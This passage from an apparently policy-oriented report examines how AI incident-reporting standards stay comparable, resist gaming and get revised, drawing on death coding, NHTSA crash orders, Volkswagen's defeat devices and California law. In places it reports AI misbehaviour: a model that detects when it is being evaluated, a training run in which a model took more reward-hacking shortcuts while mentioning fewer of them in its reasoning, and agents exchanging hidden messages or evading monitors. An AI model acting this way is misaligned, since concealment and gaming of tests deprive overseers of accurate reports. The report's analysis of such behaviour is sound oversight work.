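A ratio can also go out of date within two or three years. Doctors were writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on more certificates each year. ICD-9 counted those deaths as presenile dementia and ICD-10 counts them as Alzheimer's, so the gap between the two revisions kept widening. The ratio was 1.55 for deaths in 1996 and probably at least 1.69 for 1998, and Anderson and colleagues thought it might reach 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. The mix of AI incidents could change much faster. If groups of agents cause 5% of incidents one year and 40% the next, a ratio from the first year will be nearly useless in the second. An agency would do better to keep coding a sample of incidents under both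 the old and new versions for several years after a change.

One ratio may not suit every group either. The US health agency CDC warns that the national ratios may not be appropriate for particular ages, races or sexes, because the mix of causes differs between them. Similarly, a ratio calculated from all AI developers could mislead if applied to one company that runs far more groups of agents than its competitors.

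#### What double coding cost and what else it found

In the US, a team of doctors, statisticians, programmers and coding specialists spent more than seven years on the move to ICD-10, although double coding was only one part of this. Software recoded most of the 1996 records but rejected about 20%. Staff set aside more than 450,000 of the rejected records for manual coding and finished only 13,703 in time for the study. The rejected records included rare causes of death, maternal deaths and complications of surgery, so Anderson and colleagues left out the ratios for several such categories. Losing unusual cases would be worse in AI reporting, where they are often the reason for changing the form.

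The exercise also exposed mistakes. Part of an apparent fall in tuberculosis deaths came from an error in the coding software, which the agency planned to correct. The count of motor vehicle deaths fell by 15% because ICD-10 required the certificate to show that the vehicle had a motor. US statisticians decided to count accidents on a highway or road as motor vehicle accidents anyway, which raised the ratio from 0.8527 to 0.9754. An AI agency could look for such problems by coding a few hundred old reports under a draft taxonomy before adopting it.

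### Four versions of a crash-reporting order

US rules for reporting crashes of automated vehicles are a closer but less tidy precedent for AI incidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes under an order that the agency can amend on its own, and has amended three times in four years. The order covers automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a driver pays attention.

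| Version | In force | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | June 2021 | First reporting duty |
| First amendment | August 2021 | New online portal |
| Second amendment | May 2023 | Some changes that companies had wanted; existing informal practices written into the order |
| Third amendment | June 2025 | Longer deadlines, fewer reportable crashes and a shorter form |

NHTSA served the original order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The first amendment, NHTSA's *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting*, changed how companies submit reports but not which crashes they report or what they must say. That kind of change should do little harm to comparability. Ballard Spahr (2023), a law firm, describes the second amendment.

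The third amendment changed much more. It extended the one-day deadline to five days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies must still report any crash with an automated driving system engaged in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off or a vehicle is towed. They report less serious crashes monthly, mainly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. They must also report crashes that cause less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

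Suppose another car bumps into a stationary robotaxi and causes $600 of damage. The company had to report such a crash before June 2025 but no longer has to. If the number of minor crashes in the data falls, some of the fall will come from the rule change rather than from any improvement in the cars.

#### Which changes broke the series

According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's page for the data, several other changes also affect the counts:

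- Usually only one company now reports a crash that involves several, so there are fewer duplicate reports.
- The charts now sort crashes by the system that was engaged. Before, they sorted them by the system with which the vehicle was equipped.
- Companies had sometimes confused the two kinds of system, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the records.

NHTSA keeps reports from before and after June 2025 in separate files, so readers won't mistake them for one continuous series. But its page gives no comparability ratio for joining them. Researchers who want a longer trend have to work out which old reports the new rules would still cover.

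The data also include a real example of how a free-text option can make cases easy to miss. A company that can't say which system was engaged can enter "Unknown, see Narrative". NHTSA accepts and publishes these reports but leaves them out of its charts, so the crashes that fit the categories worst appear only in the files.

Comparing companies is even harder. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it detailed data may learn of more crashes, and therefore report more, than one that relies on customers to tell it. Companies also don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far these drive, so a higher crash count may only mean a larger fleet. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* describes plans for a permanent rule that might require both figures. AI incident reports will have the same gap unless developers disclose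 how many agents they run or for how long.

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) objects that the third amendment no longer requires some reports and does little about companies that report too few crashes. NHTSA says the changes remove unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits. Both could be right, since a report that is nearly useless for finding a defect may still help measure a trend.

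#### When the trigger changes

A comparability ratio cannot fully correct for a change in the reporting trigger, because calculating it requires the same cases under both rules. After NHTSA narrowed its trigger, nobody had to report a bump that caused $600 in damage, so there is no report to classify under both rules. Researchers can still take the older, wider set of reports and remove those that the new rule would exclude, but only where the old reports give enough detail about the damage and about which vehicle hit the other.

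California would have the opposite problem if it widened its definition of a critical safety incident, as officials recommended in November 2026. The new reports would include events that companies did not previously have to report, and the state could not go back and collect reports of such events from earlier years. It could continue the old series by asking on the form whether each incident would also have been reportable under the original definition. Counting the "yes" answers would separate a real increase from the effect of the wider definition. However, developers would still have to make the difficult judgement about deception and catastrophic risk that the original definition requires.

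## Verification and gaming

Flexible forms let companies choose how to describe their own failures, which may make the descriptions harder to check. **Verifiability** is the degree to which someone other than the reporter can check whether a reported statement is true and complete. **Gaming** means satisfying the letter of a measure or form while defeating its purpose. The case against flexible forms runs as follows:

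1. An open field lets the reporter choose the words.
2. A reporter with something to lose chooses favourable ones.
3. Outsiders cannot check a statement that lacks a shared definition.
4. So a form that lets reporters add their own fields and categories is less verifiable than a fixed one.

The first premise is true almost by definition, although a fixed list also leaves some choice, as the severity levels did for Anthropic's visa incident. How much the premise matters depends on how often reporters use their freedom. US company accounts provide years of figures on this.

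### Custom tags in company accounts

Companies that file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) attach a machine-readable tag to each figure, using a format called XBRL. Most tags come from a standard list, so software can collect the revenue of thousands of companies at once. A company may create a custom tag "if and only if an appropriate tag does not exist" on that list, so it can't create one just because it dislikes the standard tag's wording.

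The SEC's staff regularly measure how many tags are custom. The figures up to 2020 come from the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), which collects these analyses for companies that use US accounting rules. The later figures come from XBRL US (2025), an industry body. The staff's method changed slightly over the period.

| Year | Custom tags as a share of all tags |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 18% |
| 2018 | 18% |
| 2019 | 17% |
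| 2020 | 19% to 21%, depending on the type of company |
| 2023 | 18% |
| 2024 | 17% |

About one tag in six was custom, even though the rule allows custom tags only as a last resort. The rate was much higher in the explanatory notes to the accounts. Among companies filing under international accounting rules in 2019, 19% of tags in the main financial statements were custom, rising to 42% when the notes were included (XBRL US, 2020). AI incident reports are probably more like the notes than the main statements, since they mostly explain unusual events.

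XBRL International, which maintains the format, warns that excessive use of custom tags makes reports harder to compare. For example, if 17% of tags are custom and an analyst needs five figures from a company, the chance that all five have standard tags is roughly 39% (0.83 to the fifth power), assuming every figure is equally likely to have a custom tag. In practice, companies rarely need custom tags for basic totals such as net income, so simple comparisons work much better than this, and detailed ones may work worse.

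These rates don't show that companies use custom tags to hide things. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014) reports that 96% of the companies with more than half custom tags were smaller companies. The staff thought this was partly because the market for filing software was still developing. Small companies also outnumber large ones, which would account for some of the 96%. So the first premise holds for company accounts, but the second needs other evidence.

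### Banks that measured the same risks differently

Banks offer a better test because they gain directly from a low risk estimate. Regulators require a bank to fund itself partly with shareholders' money, called capital, and riskier assets require more of it. Large banks can estimate some of these risks with their own models. A lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital, which usually makes it more profitable.

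In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules for banks, asked 15 banks to calculate the capital needed for the same imaginary trading portfolio. Their answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of the spread arose because national regulators apply different multipliers to the results of the banks' models. In a separate exercise on loans, the committee found that differences in method could move a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10%, though most banks were within one point.

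A wide spread of estimates could mean that honest experts disagree. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) looked for a motive by comparing the risk estimates of US banks that had shared in the same loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same borrower. This is good evidence for the second premise, because those banks had the most to gain from a low estimate.

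The Basel Committee responded in 2017 by limiting how much a bank can benefit from using its own models. The bank must also calculate its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk) by a standard method, and the total it uses cannot be less than 72.5% of the standard result. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. An AI regulator could similarly require two results, one from the test a developer considers best and one from a common test that every developer runs.

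### What outsiders can check

The third premise is the weakest. People can sometimes check a statement without a shared definition, and having one doesn't guarantee that they can. In the visa incident, for example, "The model submitted 20 applications to a State Department website" fits no standard category, but anyone with the department's records can check it. "Severity: hazard" uses a standard value, but it is a judgement about what might have happened, and two careful people could disagree about it indefinitely.

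A reporter can also define its own terms. A system is robust if it keeps working acceptably when conditions change. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), an auditor needs a robustness claim to identify the system, its expected behaviour, the conditions, and the result that counts as a pass. For example, a developer might claim that an image classifier stays above a stated accuracy when its input images contain a stated amount of added noise.

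The same approach would work for a new field in an incident report. The claim "Our agents stayed within their limits" is too vague to check. A developer could fix this by naming the model version, the websites the agents were allowed to use, the period covered, and the kind of action that would count as a breach.

Such claims are still hard to compare, and much of what critics of flexible forms describe as a loss of verifiability is this difficulty. Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness tests differ in their attacks, data, measures and pass marks, so a result from one setting may provide little evidence about another. If two developers define a breach differently, an auditor could confirm both reports and still not know whose agents behaved better.

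#### Anchoring a new category to an old one

Anchoring, which links a new category to the nearest standard one, recovers some of that comparability. In the EU, a listed company that creates a custom tag in its XBRL accounts must normally anchor it to the standard tag with the closest wider meaning. For example, an airline might create a tag for income from selling carbon credits and anchor it to "other income". Software that doesn't recognize the new tag can still count the amount there, while an analyst who cares about carbon credits can look at it separately. If a custom tag combines several standard items, the company can anchor it to each of them, and it doesn't need to anchor subtotals.

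An AI developer might report a new kind of incident, "agents exchanged hidden messages", and file it under the existing category "loss of control". An agency with 38 ordinary loss-of-control reports and three of the new kind could publish a total of 41 to continue the old series, and list the three separately so that the new behaviour isn't hidden.

A developer can still choose a flattering anchor. Linking the hidden messages to "software malfunction", for example, would make them look harmless and keep them out of the loss-of-control total. But officials can see the new label next to its anchor and object. The agency should be able to change the anchor for its statistics while keeping the developer's original entry. Anchoring also fails when no standard category is close to the new event, and the agency then probably needs a new top-level category.

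#### Evidence and access

Retained evidence further weakens the third premise because an auditor need not rely on the developer's wording. With a tamper-evident log of what the agents received and did, the auditor can describe the event independently and compare that description with the developer's.

What an auditor can check also depends on access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

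- **Black-box access** lets the auditor send requests to a system and see its answers. This is enough to check whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack.
- **White-box access** adds the model's internal values and calculations. An auditor might use these to look for abilities that the model doesn't show in its answers.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers code, documents, data and the developer's own test results. This is the kind an auditor needs to find out whether a company left a bad result out of its system card.

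Completeness is harder to check than truth because the auditor has to look for things the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see governance records, interview staff and learn how the company allocated its computing power, which could reveal a large test the company had left out. They also want auditors to choose their own measures, since an auditor who only confirms the results of a company's preferred tests still relies on the company's choice of tests. For now they recommend the lowest of their four levels of assurance for frontier AI in general and the second-lowest for the leading developers. An auditor could not rule out serious deception at either level.

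The conclusion therefore holds mainly for the public, who see only the published report and lose a good deal when a developer uses its own categories. A competent auditor with access to the raw records loses much less, provided that someone also oversees the auditors.

### Emission tests and the Volkswagen case

A fixed measure leaves companies little choice in how they word their reports, but it lets them design products around the measure. For decades, regulators approved cars after running them on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. Every manufacturer took the same test, and anyone with the equipment could repeat it, so the results were highly verifiable by the standards used to argue against open fields.

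Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software used steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When these matched a laboratory test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road, the software weakened them, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the US limit.

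Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Repeating the official test would never have exposed it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned the work and published the results in 2014. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, met the limit on most routes, which suggested that manufacturers could comply if they chose to.

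Test results can diverge from real-world performance even when manufacturers don't use illegal software. The ICCT estimated that new European cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017. Manufacturers had learned to prepare cars for the test in ways the rules allowed, such as choosing favourable tyres.

In September 2017 the EU began requiring new models to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides as well. Traffic, weather and routes vary between drives, so the test would be much harder for software to detect. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and reduced this to 1.43 times for new models from 2020. Diesel cars approved under the new rules emitted far less in later road measurements. But the rules still count only certain temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so manufacturers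 have less reason to control pollution outside those ranges.

The EU now also collects readings from fuel meters inside new cars. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 had emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids had emitted about 3.5 times their official figures, largely because drivers charged them less often than the official test assumed. That wrong assumption was part of the test, so it distorted every manufacturer's results even if none of them cheated.

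AI models can also behave differently during a test without an engineer programming them to. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than earlier models of detecting when it was being evaluated. This problem is separate from benchmark saturation, since a test with plenty of room for higher scores can still give false reassurance about a model's behavior in ordinary use. Varying the tests and checking the results against records from real use should help, as it did with cars, but a capable model may detect a test from much subtler clues than steering wheel position.

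### A penalty that reduced disclosure

An accident at Google shows what can happen when training penalizes what a model discloses. Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, and a model sometimes learns shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often mentions the shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

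Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report on the model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them in its solutions, the model took 126 by the end and didn't mention about 46, roughly four times as many as at the start.

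In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

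The comparison with companies is loose, since a company can plan its disclosures while a training process reinforces whatever scores well. But a law could create a similar incentive if it punished companies mainly for the incidents they admitted. Reports might then fall while incidents rose. Google could tell the difference because it examined the model's solutions separately from its reasoning. A regulator would also need a second source, such as logs, reports from affected organisations or an auditor's findings. It should penalise concealment more heavily than anything a company reports promptly.

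### The dispute over OpenAI's framework

California's SB 53 uses the most flexible kind of standard, one the company writes for itself. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

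OpenAI published its framework in May 2026. It covers four categories of risk (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and describes risk tiers from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company in September of breaking the framework. According to the group, OpenAI should have assigned tiers to each new model but published none for its GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

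OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

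#### How firm the commitments are

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document in dispute, contains commitments of very different strength.

| Subject | OpenAI's commitment | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Use of risk tiers | Use them "where appropriate and practicable" | Very little, since OpenAI decides when this applies |
| Harmful manipulation | An "exploratory" approach, with no tiers described | Almost nothing |
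| Loss of control | Estimate how severe and likely the harm is; the three tiers are mostly "exploratory" | Whether any estimate exists, given access |
| Recording results | Document them in a report for each model | Whether the report exists, given access |
| Publication | Publish details in system cards "or in other reporting" | Whether any details appeared |

OpenAI doesn't plainly promise in the framework to publish a tier for every model, so the Midas Project's complaint about missing tiers is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI's defence also has a problem, because the company states in the framework that this document is its official one under California's law and that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An assessment under the Preparedness Framework therefore doesn't automatically satisfy the newer framework.

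The missing tier may not matter much for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest rating in its Preparedness Framework, and the description of that rating closely resembles tier three in the newer document. Readers cannot infer a tier for loss of control this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has relevant sections on evading monitors, obeying restrictions and unintended communication between agents, and OpenAI could argue that these are the published details it promised. But the evidence is spread across many tests, and nobody outside the company can tell which tier OpenAI thinks it supports, or whether the company reached a conclusion at all.

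An auditor could settle much of this by asking for the internal report on each model. If OpenAI estimated the risk of losing control and published nothing about it, it may have broken both its promise to publish details and its separate legal duty to summarise such assessments. If it made no estimate, it may have broken its commitment to make one. If the system card's sections summarise a proper assessment, it may have complied. California, unlike Illinois, does not require an audit.

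#### What a court could enforce

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same as for failing to report an incident. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

A court could fairly easily enforce a precise promise, such as one to publish a document by a certain date. It would struggle with "appropriate and practicable", and outside standards would be little help. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. A judge therefore could not simply compare OpenAI's assessment with an accepted method.

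An earlier dispute shows how a company can also interpret its own rules when they become inconvenient. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as having high cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes. OpenAI rejected that reading but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI clarified that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. The clarification may well reflect what OpenAI had always meant, but outsiders had no way to confirm that because OpenAI published it together with the model it exempted from the safeguards.

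Penalties for breaking self-written rules also give companies a reason to write vaguer ones. A developer that promises to publish a numerical risk tier for every model takes a legal risk that a developer promising "appropriate" assessments avoids. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to contain a few commitments, such as a stated conclusion for each category of risk, and leaving the methods to the developer. The conclusion could be "we do not know". Readers would at least learn that the company had considered the risk, and an auditor would have a specific statement to check.

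### Gaming open forms and fixed tests

Open-ended reporting forms give companies room to game how they describe their systems. A company can choose a mild word, put a new event in a harmless category, leave out a bad result or promise only what is "practicable", without changing how its systems behave. With fixed measures, a company has an incentive to tune its product to the test conditions. The number it reports is then accurate, but any harm outside those conditions goes unmeasured.

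Open forms and fixed measures need different checks. For an open form, regulators need the underlying records and someone entitled to read them. Better definitions help, but they can't reveal an event that a company never mentioned. For a fixed measure, regulators need data from ordinary use and occasional tests under conditions the company can't predict. More detailed reporting of the official result would not have caught Volkswagen, because that result was correct.

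Gaming a fixed measure may also be harder to notice. The disagreement between banks became obvious as soon as somebody gave them the same portfolio, and anyone who reads OpenAI's framework can see how much the word "appropriate" leaves open. Volkswagen, by contrast, sold its cars in the US from the 2009 model year until 2015 with official emissions figures that looked precise and consistent. A regulator that adopts a fixed AI test should therefore pay for independent checks from the beginning, even while the scores look reassuring.

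## Who may revise a standard, and how quickly

Replacing a gamed test or adding a missing category requires someone with the power to change the standard. **Revision authority** means the body entitled to make the change and the procedure it must follow. One reporting system can have several revision authorities. In California, only the Legislature can redefine the incidents that developers must report under SB 53, but the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could add categories to the reporting form without a new law, and each large developer can rewrite its own safety framework.

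### Six kinds of revision authority

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, except the one for international standards bodies.

| Who revises | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Often a year or more | Mostly borrowed from witnesses and lobbyists | Voters | Lobbying while a bill is moving |
| Government agency | Months | Depends on its budget | Courts, legislators and public consultation | Staff rely on companies for information and perhaps for their next job |
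| International standards body | 18 to 36 months | Broad, but thin on the newest AI | National members | Companies that can pay full-time delegates |
| Dedicated audit board | Months at best; untested for AI | Specialised | The government that approves its standards | Auditors and developers who sit on the board |
| Private verifiers and insurers | Weeks to months | High in their own field | Clients and, for insurers, their own losses | Verifiers want repeat business |
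| Developers | Days | The best knowledge of their own systems | Their boards, and penalties for breaking published commitments | Total, since the company writes its own rules |

Legislatures are slow because many people have to approve a bill before it becomes law. SB 813, a California law about AI auditors, took more than 18 months from its introduction in February 2025 to the governor's signature in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Legislators rewrote it several times during that time.

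An agency can move much faster if the law lets it. The US road safety agency NHTSA first amended its crash-reporting order within about two months of issuing it. But agencies need money to hire people who understand AI. Even keeping a register of AI auditors, which takes much less technical judgement than designing a safety test, can be expensive. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of such a register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

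ISO, an international body, takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* by Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 people who write standards, use them or work for competing organisations. ISO's faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval, are still slow compared with AI development and involve less scrutiny.

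ISO and IEC give each country one vote, which should limit the power of any single company. Interviewees said that large technology companies get around this by placing experts on several national committees. One compared well-paid corporate delegates, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Adding people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened nearly settled questions. OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent, so the companies with the most influence over a standard may not be those that know most about the newest systems.

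Insurers have a different reason to keep standards current, since they pay when a standard misses something. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, and proposes that similar bodies write and maintain detailed standards for AI agents, which insurers could use when deciding whom to cover. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. A more basic limit is that insurers pay only for insured losses. Anthropic's 20 stray visa applications probably cost no policyholder anything, so an insurer would have had little reason to add a category for them.

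### How old a standard is while people use it

Suppose that drafters settle a standard's content L months before publication and replace the standard every T months. The content is already L months old on the day of publication, and L + T months old just before its replacement arrives. Its age rises steadily in between, so:

**average age in force = L + T/2**

Work on ISO/IEC 25870, the planned standard for AI incident reports, began in July 2025, with publication targeted for October 2027. L is therefore at most about 27 months for anything the drafters decided after starting. ISO reviews its international standards at least every five years, which suggests a T of 60 months. The table compares this schedule with that of a hypothetical standard published every year after three months of drafting.

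| | L | T | Age at publication | Age at replacement | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25870, five-year cycle | 27 | 60 | 27 | 87 | 57 months |
| Yearly edition | 3 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 9 months |

Content that was 57 months old in December 2026 would date from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Content that was nine months old would date from March 2026, still before the Hugging Face break-in.

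Faster drafting and more frequent replacement each account for 24 months of the 48-month difference. Either change alone would leave an average age of 33 months.

The model depends on several assumptions:

- **The drafters settle everything at the start.** This makes 27 months a worst case. If they kept changing the content until a year before publication, the average age would be 42 months. However, the 29 elements that the draft takes from the OECD date from February 2025 or earlier, so those parts will be at least 32 months old at publication.
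- **A review produces a replacement.** ISO's members can also confirm a standard unchanged. If they waited five years and then spent another 27 months on a revision, T would be 87 and the average age about 70 months. A committee can also start a revision early, which would lower the figure.
- **Everybody switches on the day of publication.** If companies and agencies took a year to update their software, the content people actually used would be up to a year older.

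Some parts of a standard also go out of date faster than others. A field for the date of an incident still works after ten years, but a list of things that agents can do may be outdated within a year. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks agents can finish on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow almost fivefold in nine months and double 14 times in 57 months.

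Frequent revision makes data harder to compare across editions. If every yearly edition changed the categories, tracking a trend across five editions would require four comparability ratios, each with its own margin of error.

### Revising some parts faster than others

Different parts of a standard can change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues recommend "durable goals but evolving practices" for AI audits. The goals would state in general terms what an audit should achieve, and the practices would change as the technology does. They warn that auditors tick boxes and miss the real risks if standards are too rigid, while developers shop around for a favourable opinion and auditors cut corners if standards are too flexible.

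Roberts and Ziosi think international bodies should keep to "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, and partner with quicker organisations on the "leading edge". These would include government AI safety institutes and industry consortia, some of which already produce tests and technical guidance. On an incident form, for example, ISO could define the date, the developer and the model version, while a quicker body maintained the list of agent behaviours. Roberts and Ziosi studied only standards for bias in language models and do not present the case as representative, but ISO's drafting times are a problem for any fast-moving subject.

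Their argument is weakest on the motives of the faster standards bodies. They note that the Internet Engineering Task Force displaced ISO in internet standards, but that companies needed those standards for their products to work together. AI safety standards mostly protect other people, so companies have less reason to make them strict without outside pressure. A consortium that maintains a list of agent behaviours might keep it up to date but leave out the ones that embarrass its members.

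In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose that a standing board revise standards. They argue that a standard written today is unlikely to be good enough in a year, and that producing more one-off standards is harmful because it leaves companies with an inconsistent set that they can ignore. Their models for this board include the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which gives guidance when new accounting problems arise, and the US workplace safety agency OSHA, which publishes letters explaining how its rules apply to new cases.

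Such letters can be a quick substitute for revision. An agency with the power to interpret California's deception clause could publish a baseline for "materially increased" risk within weeks, although a court might later reject it. A letter could not have removed the requirement of death or injury from the loss-of-control clause, because that would contradict the statute.

These proposals disagree mainly over how many bodies should revise standards. Roberts and Ziosi, whose interviewees also felt overwhelmed by overlapping standards, propose partnerships, whereas Manheim and colleagues want one recognised body to decide which standards are current. A single board would be clearer, but if it were captured or slow, there would be no alternative.

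Manheim and colleagues concede that a standards board would not solve regulatory capture by itself. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The government would have to approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. To limit capture, it would have several sources of funding and many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members.

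But the PCAOB has sometimes been slow. In 2003 it adopted the accounting profession's existing standards as an interim measure, and it did not replace those on auditors' general responsibilities until 2024. A dedicated board therefore also needs deadlines for revising its standards.

Manheim and colleagues want boards to consult widely, including people AI systems might harm. This is harder for tests of AI models, because a model may learn the questions if they become public. A board could consult on what a test should measure and keep the questions secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether a new version was easier than the last.

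Quick revision also eases the dilemma between acting too early and too late, which Scott Singer and colleagues describe in *Trust but Verify*. An early mistake does less damage if somebody can correct it within months. But Singer and colleagues expect California's first choices about implementing SB 53 to shape its approach for years, which suggests corrections may be slow in practice. The Institute for Law & AI considers thresholds necessary but certain to become obsolete, so it wants definitions that officials can update quickly, regularly and easily.

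### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Both bills concern the people who check AI systems, and neither changes what developers must report under SB 53.

Successive versions of SB 813 gave authority first to private certifiers, then to a state commission, and then to an existing agency (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

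| Version | Who would have set the standards |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Private organisations, chosen by the Attorney General, would certify AI models |
| January 2026 | A new state commission would choose private verifiers |
| June 2026 | The commission would write two tiers of standards for auditors to apply |
| As signed | The Government Operations Agency sets criteria for verifiers, who propose their own methods |

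The first version of the bill would have granted immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813*, 2025). This would have given developers a strong incentive to seek a lenient certifier. The signed law removes most of that incentive, because a court may treat an audit under an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Some supporters of the commission wanted the flexibility that SB 53's definitions lack. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, quotes the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the bill for leaving technical requirements to a standing body. The Alliance's reasoning was that requirements written into the statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

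The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have the expertise to maintain standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. It contrasted the commission with established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The point about breadth is fair, but the time those bodies take is the reason for wanting a faster one. The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public notice and comment.

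#### What the signed laws allow

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it wants to use and, once designated, reports annually on its methods and any changes to the information in its application.

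The framework leaves most of the authority to revise tests with the verifiers. A verifier could apparently drop a saturated benchmark and tell the agency in its next yearly report. That makes it easy to keep tests current, but two verifiers might test the same model in ways that aren't comparable. The law also doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier.

The agency must review its own criteria "regularly", but without a deadline, nobody can tell when a review is late. The June version of the bill required a review at least once a year, but legislators changed this so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing a growing number of standards. The signed law requires far fewer documents from the agency than the commission would have produced, so a yearly review would now be manageable.

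Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029 only auditors on a state register may audit the controls that companies need in order to comply with California law. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" suited to the system, where such standards exist. The law names no edition, so an auditor's duty changes whenever the recognised standard does, without action by the Legislature.

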